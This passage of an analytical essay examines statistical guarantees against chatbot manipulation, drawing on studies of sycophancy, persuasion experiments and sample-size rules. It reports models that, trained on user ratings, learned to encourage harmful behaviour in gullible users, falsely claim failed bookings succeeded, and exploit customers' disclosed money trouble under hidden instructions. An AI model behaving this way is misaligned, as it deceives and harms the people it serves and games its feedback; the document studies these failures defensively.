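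If the prosecutor investigated thoroughly, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. Instead, he chooses an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and each innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it flags the 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge sees that a flagged defendant has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty, so she convicts all 60. Half the people she convicts are innocent, even though her reasoning is correct.

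The judge's starting odds on guilt are 3 to 7 and she convicts at even odds, so an innocent person's chance of being convicted is at most 3/7. The prosecutor achieves that maximum. As Kamenica and Gentzkow put it, Bayes' rule fixes only the average of the judge's later beliefs and leaves their distribution open.

The judge loses nothing from the prosecutor's investigation. If she had acquitted everybody without it, she would have been right 70% of the time. With it, she is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 unflagged ones, which is again 70%. A listener who understands the speaker never expects to do worse by acting on a message, because she could always ignore it and do what she would have done anyway.

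If the listeners are all ideal reasoners, a standard that forbids only *expected* harm to the listener, compared with silence, therefore permits almost every policy, including a lender's chatbot that copies the prosecutor's strategy. Suppose 30 of every 100 applicants are suited to a loan, and applicants sign if the loan is at least as likely to suit them as not. The chatbot recommends the loan to all 30 and to 30 of the others, and all 60 sign. The exceptions are policies whose messages harm the listener directly, such as by taking up her time or disturbing her peace of mind, or harm other people, as the prosecutor's harm innocent defendants.

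This chatbot fails a guarantee that limits the probability of a bad outcome, because an applicant who shouldn't borrow signs with probability 43%, far above any sensible $\varepsilon$. So even with ideal listeners, the result depends heavily on whether the engineer subtracts the harm to some applicants from the benefit to others.

The example also assumes that the listener knows the speaker's method. A chatbot's policy is fixed in advance, much like the prosecutor's investigation, but its users can't inspect it.

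### Listeners with the wrong picture of the chatbot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) wanted to understand how some people became dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, they simulated users who reason perfectly about a chatbot that tends to agree with them.

In each simulation, a user starts out undecided between a truth and a falsehood, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. She first states an opinion drawn at random according to her current belief, so a user who is 70% sure vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time. The chatbot then looks at two new facts, each pointing to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the falsehood with probability 2/5, and reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks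 whichever fact best supports the opinion she just voiced. The user then updates her belief, treating the report as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

Chandra and colleagues gave the simulated chatbot a fixed probability of being sycophantic in each round, which they varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For each setting, they ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the falsehood. They did this for chatbots that could make up facts and for chatbots that could only select true ones. They also compared "naive" users, who took the chatbot to be impartial, with "informed" users, who knew it might be sycophantic but not how often.

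Very few naive users reached 99% confidence in the falsehood when a chatbot that could fabricate was never sycophantic, but half did when it always was. Even a sycophancy rate of 0.1 made a statistically significant difference. A chatbot that made up facts at random also misled some naive users, but fewer at every rate, so agreeing with the user did harm beyond that of the false facts.

Restricting the chatbot to true facts helped but did not solve the problem. The share of naive users who spiralled still rose with sycophancy, and the increase was again significant at sycophancy levels of 0.1 and above.

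The arithmetic of a single round explains why these users lose the 1/99 protection. Suppose a naive user has just voiced the false opinion.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Chance that its reply supports the falsehood | Average multiplier on her odds |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 1.0 |
| Sycophantic, true facts only | 64% | 1.2 |
| Sycophantic, may fabricate | 100% | 1.5 |

A truthful sycophant can support the falsehood whenever at least one of its two facts does, which has a probability of $1 - (3/5)^2$, or 64%. The user multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 1.5 when the chatbot supports it and divides them by 1.5 when it doesn't, so on average they grow by 20%. The game is no longer fair, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply. If she had known the chatbot was a truthful sycophant, she would have multiplied her odds by only about 1.3 after a confirmation and divided them by 2.25 after a contradiction,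 and they would have stayed the same on average.

When she voices the true opinion, the same bias pushes her towards the truth, which is why the simulated users split into two confident camps. With the impartial chatbot, her model of it is correct and the bound holds. She needs twelve more false-leaning replies than true-leaning ones to reach 99% confidence in the false opinion, and the chance that this ever happens is $(2/3)^{12}$, about 0.8%.

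The naive user is an "ideal Bayesian" only in a narrow sense. She assigns zero probability to the chatbot flattering her, so she can't learn that it does, however much it flatters her. Most people who have used a chatbot give that possibility some weight, so the informed user is the more interesting case for a guarantee.

### How far knowing about flattery helps

The informed user starts by treating every sycophancy rate as equally probable. She then learns about the rate and about vaccines together, by noticing how often the chatbot's replies match what she has just told it. Chandra and colleagues found that informed users spiralled much less often than naive ones at every rate. Their risk with a chatbot that could fabricate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot at rates from 0.1 to 0.5, but fell from 0.6 onwards because heavy flattery is easy to spot. Their risk with a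 chatbot confined to true facts kept rising with the rate and was significantly above the impartial baseline from 0.2. The truthful chatbot was more dangerous to informed users than the fabricating one, and the researchers suspect this is because selected truths leave a weaker statistical pattern to detect.

The bound still constrains these results, but only on average. The informed user's odds are a fair game if we draw the sycophancy rate at random from her own prior, so her risk averaged over that prior is at most 1/99. The risk can exceed 1/99 at one rate only if it is below 1/99 at others. This limits what the paper's title can mean for informed users, because sycophancy raises their risk but the average stays within about one percent. Chandra and colleagues reply, fairly, that small increases matter when a billion people use these systems.

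A worst-case guarantee has to hold for the chatbot the company actually built, not just on average over the chatbots the user considers possible. Suppose the user considers only eleven rates and gives each a probability of 1/11. Since the average of the eleven risks is at most 1/99, none can exceed 11/99, or about 11%. In general, the bound for a given chatbot is 1/99 divided by the probability she initially gave that chatbot. If she gave it zero probability, as the naive user does with every flatterer, there is no bound. The simulations use a continuous prior, which gives every exact rate zero probability, so for them the argument limits only the average risk.

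A more cautious listener could restore the full protection. Before believing a claim, she would consider every kind of chatbot she might be talking to, pick the one that would best explain the conversation if the claim were false, and require odds of at least 99 to 1 against that explanation. Her chance of being misled is then at most 1/99, whichever chatbot on her list is real. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* describes the general tool for this, the *e-process*, which replaces the simple martingale when there are several hypotheses about the source. But this listener is more suspicious than a Bayesian, so she will learn more slowly from an honest chatbot.

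People in experiments seem closer to the naive user. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2, 4, 6. Over three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence and received another example from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people will guess something narrower, such as "each number goes up by two".

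When the examples were drawn at random from a list of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9% when the chatbot had no special instructions about which examples to give and 8.4% when it was told to pick examples that fitted the participant's guess. Confidence rose by similar amounts with the uninstructed chatbot and the deliberately sycophantic one. The sycophantic chatbot's examples were all supposed to obey the true rule, so participants could reach a wrong answer from genuine examples alone. The gap between the uninstructed chatbot and the random list is large, but that comparison was exploratory, and one of the planned comparisons, between confirming and disconfirming examples, wasn't statistically significant.

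The envelope therefore needs two limits. The first is on how badly a listener weighs evidence, which Grether's exponents describe. The second is on how wrong she may be about the chatbot, and it matters more, because the naive users had no protection even with a perfectly calibrated $b$ of 1. The developer can reduce her error about the chatbot by training it to behave as people already assume it does.

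### Who can be fooled on average

A listener can have a wrong model of the speaker without being open to exploitation. In *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?*, Spiegler considers people who have plenty of accurate data but interpret them through mistaken beliefs about what causes what. He calls such a person systematically fooled if her estimates are wrong on average.

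He represents the picture as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. A person is protected from being systematically fooled, whatever the facts are, if and only if her graph is "perfect", meaning that an arrow links any two things she regards as direct causes of a third. She risks being fooled when she treats two causes as independent and they aren't.

His example is a firm that can secretly sponsor reviews of its products, half of which are good. A review gives one point if the product is good and one more if the review is sponsored. Consumers know that both quality and sponsorship affect reviews, and they know how common sponsorship is, but they assume that good and bad products are equally likely to be sponsored. The firm exploits this by sponsoring only bad products. If sponsorship costs nothing, the firm does best by sponsoring half of the bad products.

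Then every good product gets one point, as do half the bad ones, and the other bad ones get none. A one-point review should make a consumer 67% confident that the product is good. But a quarter of all reviews are sponsored, and she assumes that they are spread evenly, so she is 75% confident. Her average confidence over all reviews is 9/16, although only 1/2 of the products are good. The firm can gain at most the difference, 1/16, from her.

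Two consumers with cruder beliefs are safer. One believes that content depends only on quality and that firms reward good reviews afterwards. The other believes that quality affects reviews only through sponsorship. Both are wrong, but the firm can't raise their average opinion because both have perfect graphs. An engineer could therefore admit some badly mistaken listeners to the class without weakening the guarantee, provided that the guarantee concerns average beliefs. It usually shouldn't, because a listener can be right on average and still make bad decisions, as the prosecutor's judge does when she convicts 30 innocent people.

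### Testing for the envelope without knowing the truth

Checking whether real users stay inside the band would normally require knowing what they ought to believe. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give a test that doesn't require this knowledge. A Bayesian who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be getting more certain. They define *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in her belief, and *uncertainty* at a belief of $p$ as $p(1-p)$. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever the evidence was.

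In their example, someone watches two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will be heads. She starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is heads, she goes to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. If it is tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The two cases are equally likely, so her average movement is 3/16, which matches her initial uncertainty, as it should.

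The test is connected to the exponents. In the simple settings that Augenblick and Rabin analysed, over-reaction to evidence and neglect of the prior produce too much movement, at least when strong enough, and the opposite errors produce too little. But the test can't distinguish over-reaction from neglect of the prior without some knowledge of the right beliefs.

One person's history is rarely conclusive. For someone who starts at 50% and eventually learns the truth, movement above 2.69 would be enough to reject Bayesian reasoning with 95% confidence, but reaching that would take about eleven swings between 25% and 75%. Larger datasets are more informative. In one, more than three thousand forecasters gave running predictions on nearly 300 geopolitical events. Their predictions moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified, and those who moved too much on one question tended to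 do so on others. Brown and Chan's *How Much Can I Make?* (2025) reports a far larger excess in a national survey of Americans' wage expectations, where movement was 518% of the fall in uncertainty. Its simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to account for this. So people who are paid to forecast may be near the band, while people thinking about their own prospects may be far outside it.

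A company could run this test on users who report their beliefs during conversations. It would reveal users who swing from view to view, but it can miss users whom the chatbot flatters. Batista and Griffiths proved that when a chatbot draws its examples from the user's own hypothesis, the population's average belief stays the same from one round to the next, even as individuals grow more confident. Bayesian beliefs behave the same way, so the test detects nothing wrong until the truth comes out and confident people have to reverse themselves. In simulations by Chandra's group, the confidence of a user who hears only support for the falsehood climbs smoothly from 50% to 99%, with a movement of only 0.03 against a fall in uncertainty of 0.24. A population of such users would fail the test for moving too little, which would make the chatbot's effect look like stubbornness.

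### Whose rationality

One objection is that nobody agrees on what rationality requires, so an envelope is only the engineer's opinion presented as mathematics. The objection has some merit. Bayes' rule doesn't determine a person's starting beliefs, so two neighbours can both follow it faithfully while one gives a claim a 5% chance and the other gives it 95%. Some supposed errors may also be sensible for people with limited minds. Augenblick and colleagues explain the over-reading of weak evidence by assuming that people can't perceive the strength of evidence exactly and adjust their impressions towards the middle, as a good statistician would. When the thing one is looking for is rare, looking for examples that fit one's own guess can be an efficient way to learn, even though it badly misled players in the number game.

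The envelope can accommodate much of this disagreement. If two schools of thought recommend different reactions to a message, the engineer can include both. To exclude the constructed listeners, she needs only the premise that irrelevant words shouldn't change a belief, which very few theorists of rationality would dispute.

Disputes about the width of the band are harder to avoid because they change the verdicts. The chatbot's sentence about "most borrowers" passes if the band stops at a $b$ of 1.14 and fails if the band goes any higher. As with the average consumer, experiments alone can't settle where to set the limit. Stating it as a number at least makes the choice visible, and critics can calculate what a different choice would have permitted.

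A band can't be built for some conversations, because a likelihood ratio requires a fact for the message to bear on. It can be applied to whether a loan is affordable, but not to whether a tax is fair or whether a woman should care more about her career. A chatbot may change her mind on such questions without telling her anything that bears on a fact. The band also doesn't cover a borrower who knows that the loan is a mistake but signs because the chatbot has worn her down.

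## Replacing every human with nearly every human

A statistician could account for the worn-down borrower without modelling her mind. He would draw people at random from the chatbot's users, let them talk to it, and count how many it manipulates.

Such a count can support a guarantee that protects nearly every user instead of every conceivable one. Let $D$ be the distribution of human models among the users, which records how common each kind of person is, and let $d$ be the share of people whom the chatbot may fail. The guarantee then reads:

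$$\Pr_{h \sim D}\Big[\Pr_{\pi,h}[\text{outcome} \in B] > \varepsilon\Big] \le d.$$

The chatbot fails a person if her chance of a bad outcome, the inner probability, exceeds $\varepsilon$. The man who takes out a loan when he reads "9:14" no longer blocks the guarantee, because practically nobody like him exists, and the engineer doesn't have to argue about whether he is possible.

Whether this repair works depends on what real people are like. If the population consisted of the constructed listeners A to D in equal numbers, each safe after a different reply, every policy would still fail at least three quarters of them.

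### People and conversations

Developers usually have records of conversations, not of people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for exchanges that could leave users with distorted beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their own values. Severe potential for distorting beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The study mostly measured what a conversation could lead to, so this figure isn't a rate of manipulation. It also isn't a rate per person, because privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single transcripts.

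Small rates per conversation add up, just as the risks of single turns do. If a user has $m$ conversations, and the chatbot independently manipulates her with probability $q_i$ in conversation $i$, the chance that it does so at least once is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{m}(1 - q_i).$$

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for the risk across all the queries a model receives. It points out that a typical evaluation has hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. For someone who talks to a chatbot once a day, a risk of 1 in 10,000 per conversation becomes 3.6% over a year and 31% over ten years.

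However, the failures may all fall on the same people. If the chatbot manipulates one user in 10,000 in every conversation and never manipulates anyone else, the rate per conversation is still 1 in 10,000, but after a year it has harmed only 0.01% of users. That rate alone can't distinguish these cases, so an evaluator who wants to bound $d$ has to follow people over time. Waiting for complaints isn't enough, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as moderately or severely risky.

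### Three divided by the number of people

Suppose an evaluator draws $n$ people independently from $D$ and the chatbot manipulates none of them. If it manipulates a share $d$ of all users, the probability of such a clean result is $(1-d)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $d$ gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$d = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. The "rule of 3" approximates this formula well because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that drug regulators require this rule for side effects that never appeared in the trials.

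| Rate to certify | People needed, with no failures | Manipulated people still allowed among a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 1,000 |

If the chatbot manipulates one participant, certifying a manipulation rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 people instead of 30,000. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* suggests requiring 99% confidence that the success rate is below 0.1%, which would take about 4,600 attempts on each task without one success.

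A chatbot can also pass the test by luck. If its true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of passing with 30,000 people. If a developer tests twenty such chatbots, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

A single trial per person can't show how unevenly the risk is spread, as with the volunteers who each read one sentence about a loan, so the rule bounds only the average chance of manipulation. An average of 1 in 10,000 is possible even if almost 1% of users each face a chance just above 1%. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the test would therefore certify a $d$ of only 1 in 100.

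*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "zero events" proves little unless we know how thoroughly the researchers looked, in how many patients and for how long. If the evaluator's questionnaire detects only half of the people the chatbot manipulated, the limit doubles to $6/n$. Finding no manipulation in one-hour sessions also doesn't show whether a year of daily use would manipulate anyone.

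### What ten thousand participants can establish

Google DeepMind has run a study large enough to compare with these numbers. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India and tested Gemini 3 Pro in three domains. In public policy, participants considered questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements. Everyone stated a position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after.

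About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side and did not talk to a chatbot. Another third talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive them. The rest talked to one instructed to use manipulative tactics. The researchers then offered participants what looked like real choices, such as signing a petition or staking a small bonus on the investment plan.

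The table shows how many of the people who started out against the promoted option ended up favouring it.

| Domain | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In policy and finance, both chatbots changed significantly more minds than the cards did. In health, only the chatbot with manipulative instructions did. Effects on behaviour were smaller. In finance, 62% of people staked their bonus after talking to the manipulative chatbot, compared with 52% after the cards. Neither chatbot significantly increased political donations or spending on supplements.

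In the policy conversations, a language model acting as judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% for the chatbot without that instruction. Yet the two changed opponents' minds at nearly the same rate. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while vilifying an out-group and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have turned to fear when people were already resisting. The judge also matched human labels only 57% of the time on hard cases. Since the instruction did make the chatbot more effective in the health conversations, we can conclude only that the frequency of manipulative tactics doesn't *consistently* predict their effect. A developer therefore can't replace the 30,000 people with a count of tactics in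 transcripts.

Only 6,812 of the participants talked to the chatbot. Even if it had manipulated none of them, the rule of 3 would only bound the rate at about 1 in 2,270, which allows as many as 440,000 manipulated people among a billion users. That bound pools three domains, three countries and two sets of instructions. Within a single domain, the best bound would be between about 1 in 700 and 1 in 800.

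The rule doesn't apply to the actual results, however, because many people also changed their minds after reading the cards. Nobody can see what a particular participant would have done in the other condition. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out what an experiment can still reveal. Let $g_0$ be the share of people with a good outcome without the system and $g_1$ the share with it. If nothing else is known about the participants, the share whom the system harmed lies between

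$$\max(g_0 - g_1,\, 0) \quad\text{and}\quad \min(g_0,\, 1 - g_1).$$

Staking the bonus in the finance study can serve as an example of a bad outcome. After the cards, 48% of people kept their bonus, and after the manipulative chatbot, 38% did. The share who staked it because they saw the chatbot instead of the cards could be anywhere from 10% to 48%, even before allowing for sampling error. In the health study, 90% kept their bonus after the cards and 89% after the chatbot. Despite this small difference, the chatbot might have caused 11% of people to spend the money and stopped nearly as many others from spending it. Knowing more about the participants can narrow these ranges, but rarely to a single figure.

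So a clean test needs a bad outcome that almost never happens without the chatbot, such as taking out a ruinous and obviously foolish loan. But Akbulut and colleagues used small stakes because they consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), which presents the study for Google DeepMind, cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

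### Fourteen points, twenty-one points and one point

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure average effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion by about 14 points compared with a chat on an unrelated topic. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after coaching. The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, apparently because it could then make fewer factual claims. In the fourth experiment, the AI raised donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, and professional canvassers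 raised them by 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Participants in such experiments have to hold the persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion without that requirement. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed it. This shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

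The difference shows again why rates per conversation and per person need separate treatment. The covert chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it. Rarity doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received over twice as many persuasive messages and were no more persuaded. Passing remarks probably persuade people less than a sustained argument does.

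Neither average shows much about the most susceptible people. A shift of 14 points could mean that everyone moved by 14, or that one person in seven went from complete opposition to complete agreement while nobody else moved. The covert experiment's 1-point estimate has a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the chatbot could have won over one person in thirty, on balance, or none.

More participants would narrow the interval only slowly, because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With the same design, it would take about 180 million people to narrow it to a hundredth of a percentage point either way, or 1 in 10,000. The rule of 3 needs only 30,000 people to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 if none of them shows the outcome, but it requires an outcome that doesn't also occur in the control group.

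### Who is susceptible

An evaluator who knew which people were susceptible could find rare failures more efficiently by concentrating on them. In *Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (2024), Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek had visitors at two events play a quiz with hints from a language model, some of them deliberately misleading. Players followed the misleading hints a third of the time. Their susceptibility did not differ significantly by age, gender or education, or between a machine-learning conference and an event mostly for high-school students. Players who had seen a larger share of truthful hints were worse at spotting false ones.

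The quiz used Llama 2, now a very old model, and only 48 of the games came from the conference, so it could have missed real differences. Larger experiments haven't found a clear profile either. Hackenburg and colleagues tested fourteen characteristics and found that two, a person's initial attitude and knowledge of the issue, predicted the AI's advantage over human persuaders, which isn't the same as susceptibility to AI. In the covert experiment, people who trusted the chatbot moved more than those who didn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

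The result about truthful hints suggests that a chatbot can make people more susceptible just by being right for a while. If so, a guarantee based on tests of newcomers would understate the rate of susceptibility among regular users.

### Every subgroup and every nearby population

The rate of manipulation can be low overall but high in a small group. If a chatbot manipulates 1 in 10,000 users overall, it may still manipulate 10% of a group that makes up a thousandth of them, such as people with a recent bereavement. An engineer can rule this out by requiring the same bound on the rate in every subgroup she can identify, as drug-safety analysts do when they apply the rule of 3 within age and gender groups.

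Each group then needs its own 30,000 participants without a failure. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups, which would require about 30 million people. With that many tests, some groups would pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all the groups together, she would need about 99,000 people in each, or 100 million in total. Even this protects susceptible people only if they share a characteristic that she thought to record.

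She can avoid labels by lowering $d$. If the chatbot manipulates a share $d$ of all users, its rate in any group making up a share $\alpha$ of users is at most $d/\alpha$. To guarantee a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 in every group containing at least 1% of users, she needs an overall rate of at most 1 in a million, which takes about 3 million participants with no failures to show. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards a single user, the requirement becomes a worst-case guarantee again, but only for people who exist.

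The population may also change after the test. The engineer can require the bound to hold for every population close to the one she sampled, but she has to define "close". If no kind of person becomes more than $k$ times as common as in the sample, the rate can rise to at most $kd$, so with $k = 10$ she needs 300,000 clean participants to certify 1 in 10,000. (This matches the rule for groups, because members of a group that makes up a tenth of users are ten times as common within the group as among all users.) If she instead allows people from outside the sampled population to replace any 1% of users, the limit becomes $d$ plus about 1%, and no sample is large enough to bring it below 1%.

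Multiplying doesn't help with people who are missing from the sample. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between India and the two Western countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, which is a good reason not to apply a British test to Indian users. Those comparisons pool the chatbot and card groups, though, so they may partly reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or spend a bonus. People in crisis probably seldom sign up for paid online studies, yet Sharma and colleagues saw signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations. Among 6,812 recruits who matched ordinary use in this respect, about 23 would be severely vulnerable. Even if the chatbot manipulated none of the 23, its manipulation rate among such people could be as high as 12%.

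## The credulous people a restricted guarantee leaves out

Most of the guarantees described so far leave some real people out. A rationality envelope that stops at an exponent of 2 doesn't cover the borrower who treats a likelihood ratio of 3 as 30, and a guarantee for nearly every user permits the chatbot to fail a share $d$ of them. The harm that such people suffer, and that the guarantee doesn't count, is its *protection gap*. If $D(h)$ is the share of users who respond like human model $h$, the gap under a policy $\pi$ is

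$$G(\pi) = \sum_{h \notin H} D(h)\,\text{harm}(\pi, h).$$

A guarantee for the class $H$ can hold however large this sum is. The sum may be large even if few people are outside the class, because developers train chatbots to score well on some measure, and training can raise the score by changing how the chatbot treats exactly those people.

Suppose a lender trains its chatbot to collect thumbs-up ratings from 1,000 borrowers. The guarantee covers 980 of them and leaves out the other 20, who are credulous. The chatbot may give covered borrowers an honest reply but not a flattering one ("you'll have no trouble with this loan"). The honest reply gets a thumbs-up from 70% of the covered borrowers and 50% of the credulous ones, while the flattering reply gets one from 95% of the credulous.

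| Policy | Thumbs-up from the 980 | Thumbs-up from the 20 | Total | Does the guarantee hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 686 | 10 | 696 | Yes |
| Honest with the 980, flattering with the 20 | 686 | 19 | 705 | Yes |

If the chatbot can tell the two groups apart, training favours the second policy. If it can't, the guarantee forces it to be honest with everyone, so the credulous borrowers benefit even though the guarantee doesn't cover them. Even then, a reply that is safe for a moderately trusting borrower can still mislead a credulous one.

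The people outside the class may also be the easiest to exploit. An engineer who caps how strongly a listener may respond to a sentence leaves out the listeners whom a sentence moves most. (Unusually suspicious listeners fall outside too, but they are hard to talk into anything.)

### Training on thumbs-up ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this happening in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each of four settings, the model talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then retrained it to make liked replies more likely and disliked ones less likely, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped improving.

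| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants approval for something harmful, such as drug use or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error the user can't see | Claim the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of travelling |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
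| Political questions | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

At first every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could get a thumbs-up. Before training, the model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Within a few rounds of training it began to behave harmfully, and its behaviour grew more extreme. The same happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

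Not everyone who talks to a chatbot about a drug problem wants encouragement to use drugs, so in the therapy setting Williams and colleagues made most users non-gameable and reduced the gameable share to as little as 2%. The background text implied that gameable users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gameable users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading as the gameable share fell, and it persisted when the text no longer described the gameable users as gullible.

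Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm. Mixing in standard safety data barely helped, even when it made up 75% of the training data. They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions of this filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the model trained with the filter stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

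Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity missed most of the damage, and the trained models often scored no worse on them than the original. When only 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the difference in scores disappeared. Adding safety data improved the scores without removing the manipulative behaviour.

The researchers programmed the gameable users to reward harmful replies. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to identify such users if they exist, but not that 2% of real users are gameable. The model also had an unusually clear description of each user.

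### Newer models and real products

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users too much. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the signal holding flattery in check. The episode confirms that such ratings can push a deployed model towards flattery, but it doesn't show that the model flattered vulnerable people more than others.

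Meta has also trained on its users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company revised its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions to make them more engaging. The main reward came from trained annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies. Models that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up helped select further training examples. In week-long trials, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, and one of them raised a measure of engagement depth by 19.4%. These averages can't show how the chatbots affected their most suggestible users.

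Relying on annotators removes part of the danger. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn tricks that work on annotators in general but can't target one person's weakness. Sharma and colleagues found that users liked risky conversations more than average, and also tested a standard preference model, the kind of program that stands in for human judges during training. For each of 360 invented prompts, they picked the reply it scored highest from up to 32 candidates. This didn't substantially change the share of replies that took over the user's judgement, so the preference model didn't protect users from that harm.

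The best evidence on recent models comes from Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They had 15 language models act as a company's chat assistant, with a hidden instruction to promote whichever of two options the model did not recommend on its own. In one example, an airline customer with very little money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without the instruction, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it used her shortage of money as a reason to take the voucher.

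The researchers sent each model pairs of messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". They counted how often the reply used that sentence as leverage. Fourteen of the 15 models followed the hidden goal, and 12 exploited distress or money trouble more than the matched alternative. In the nine open models, disclosing distress raised the rate of exploitation by 6.7 percentage points, and disclosing money trouble by 10.4. For the newest Gemini model, the increases were 19.4 and 21.6 points.

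However, the open models exploited customers who said they knew little about the subject slightly less than those who claimed to understand it. Two GPT models showed no significant tendency to target anyone. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever followed the hidden goal, and GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to use money as leverage when the customer was short of it. So a model can use the same disclosure to protect a customer.

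The models in this study got their goal from an instruction, not from training on feedback, and nobody measured whether real customers would have obeyed. The study still shows that many current models will use a weakness against the person who disclosed it, without special training to do so.

### How many people are at risk

No one has measured how many chatbot users are credulous in the sense that matters here. The available figures are counts of risky conversations, patients or people in distress.

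| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Weekly users with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Weekly users with possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| Sharma and colleagues, 2026 | Claude conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
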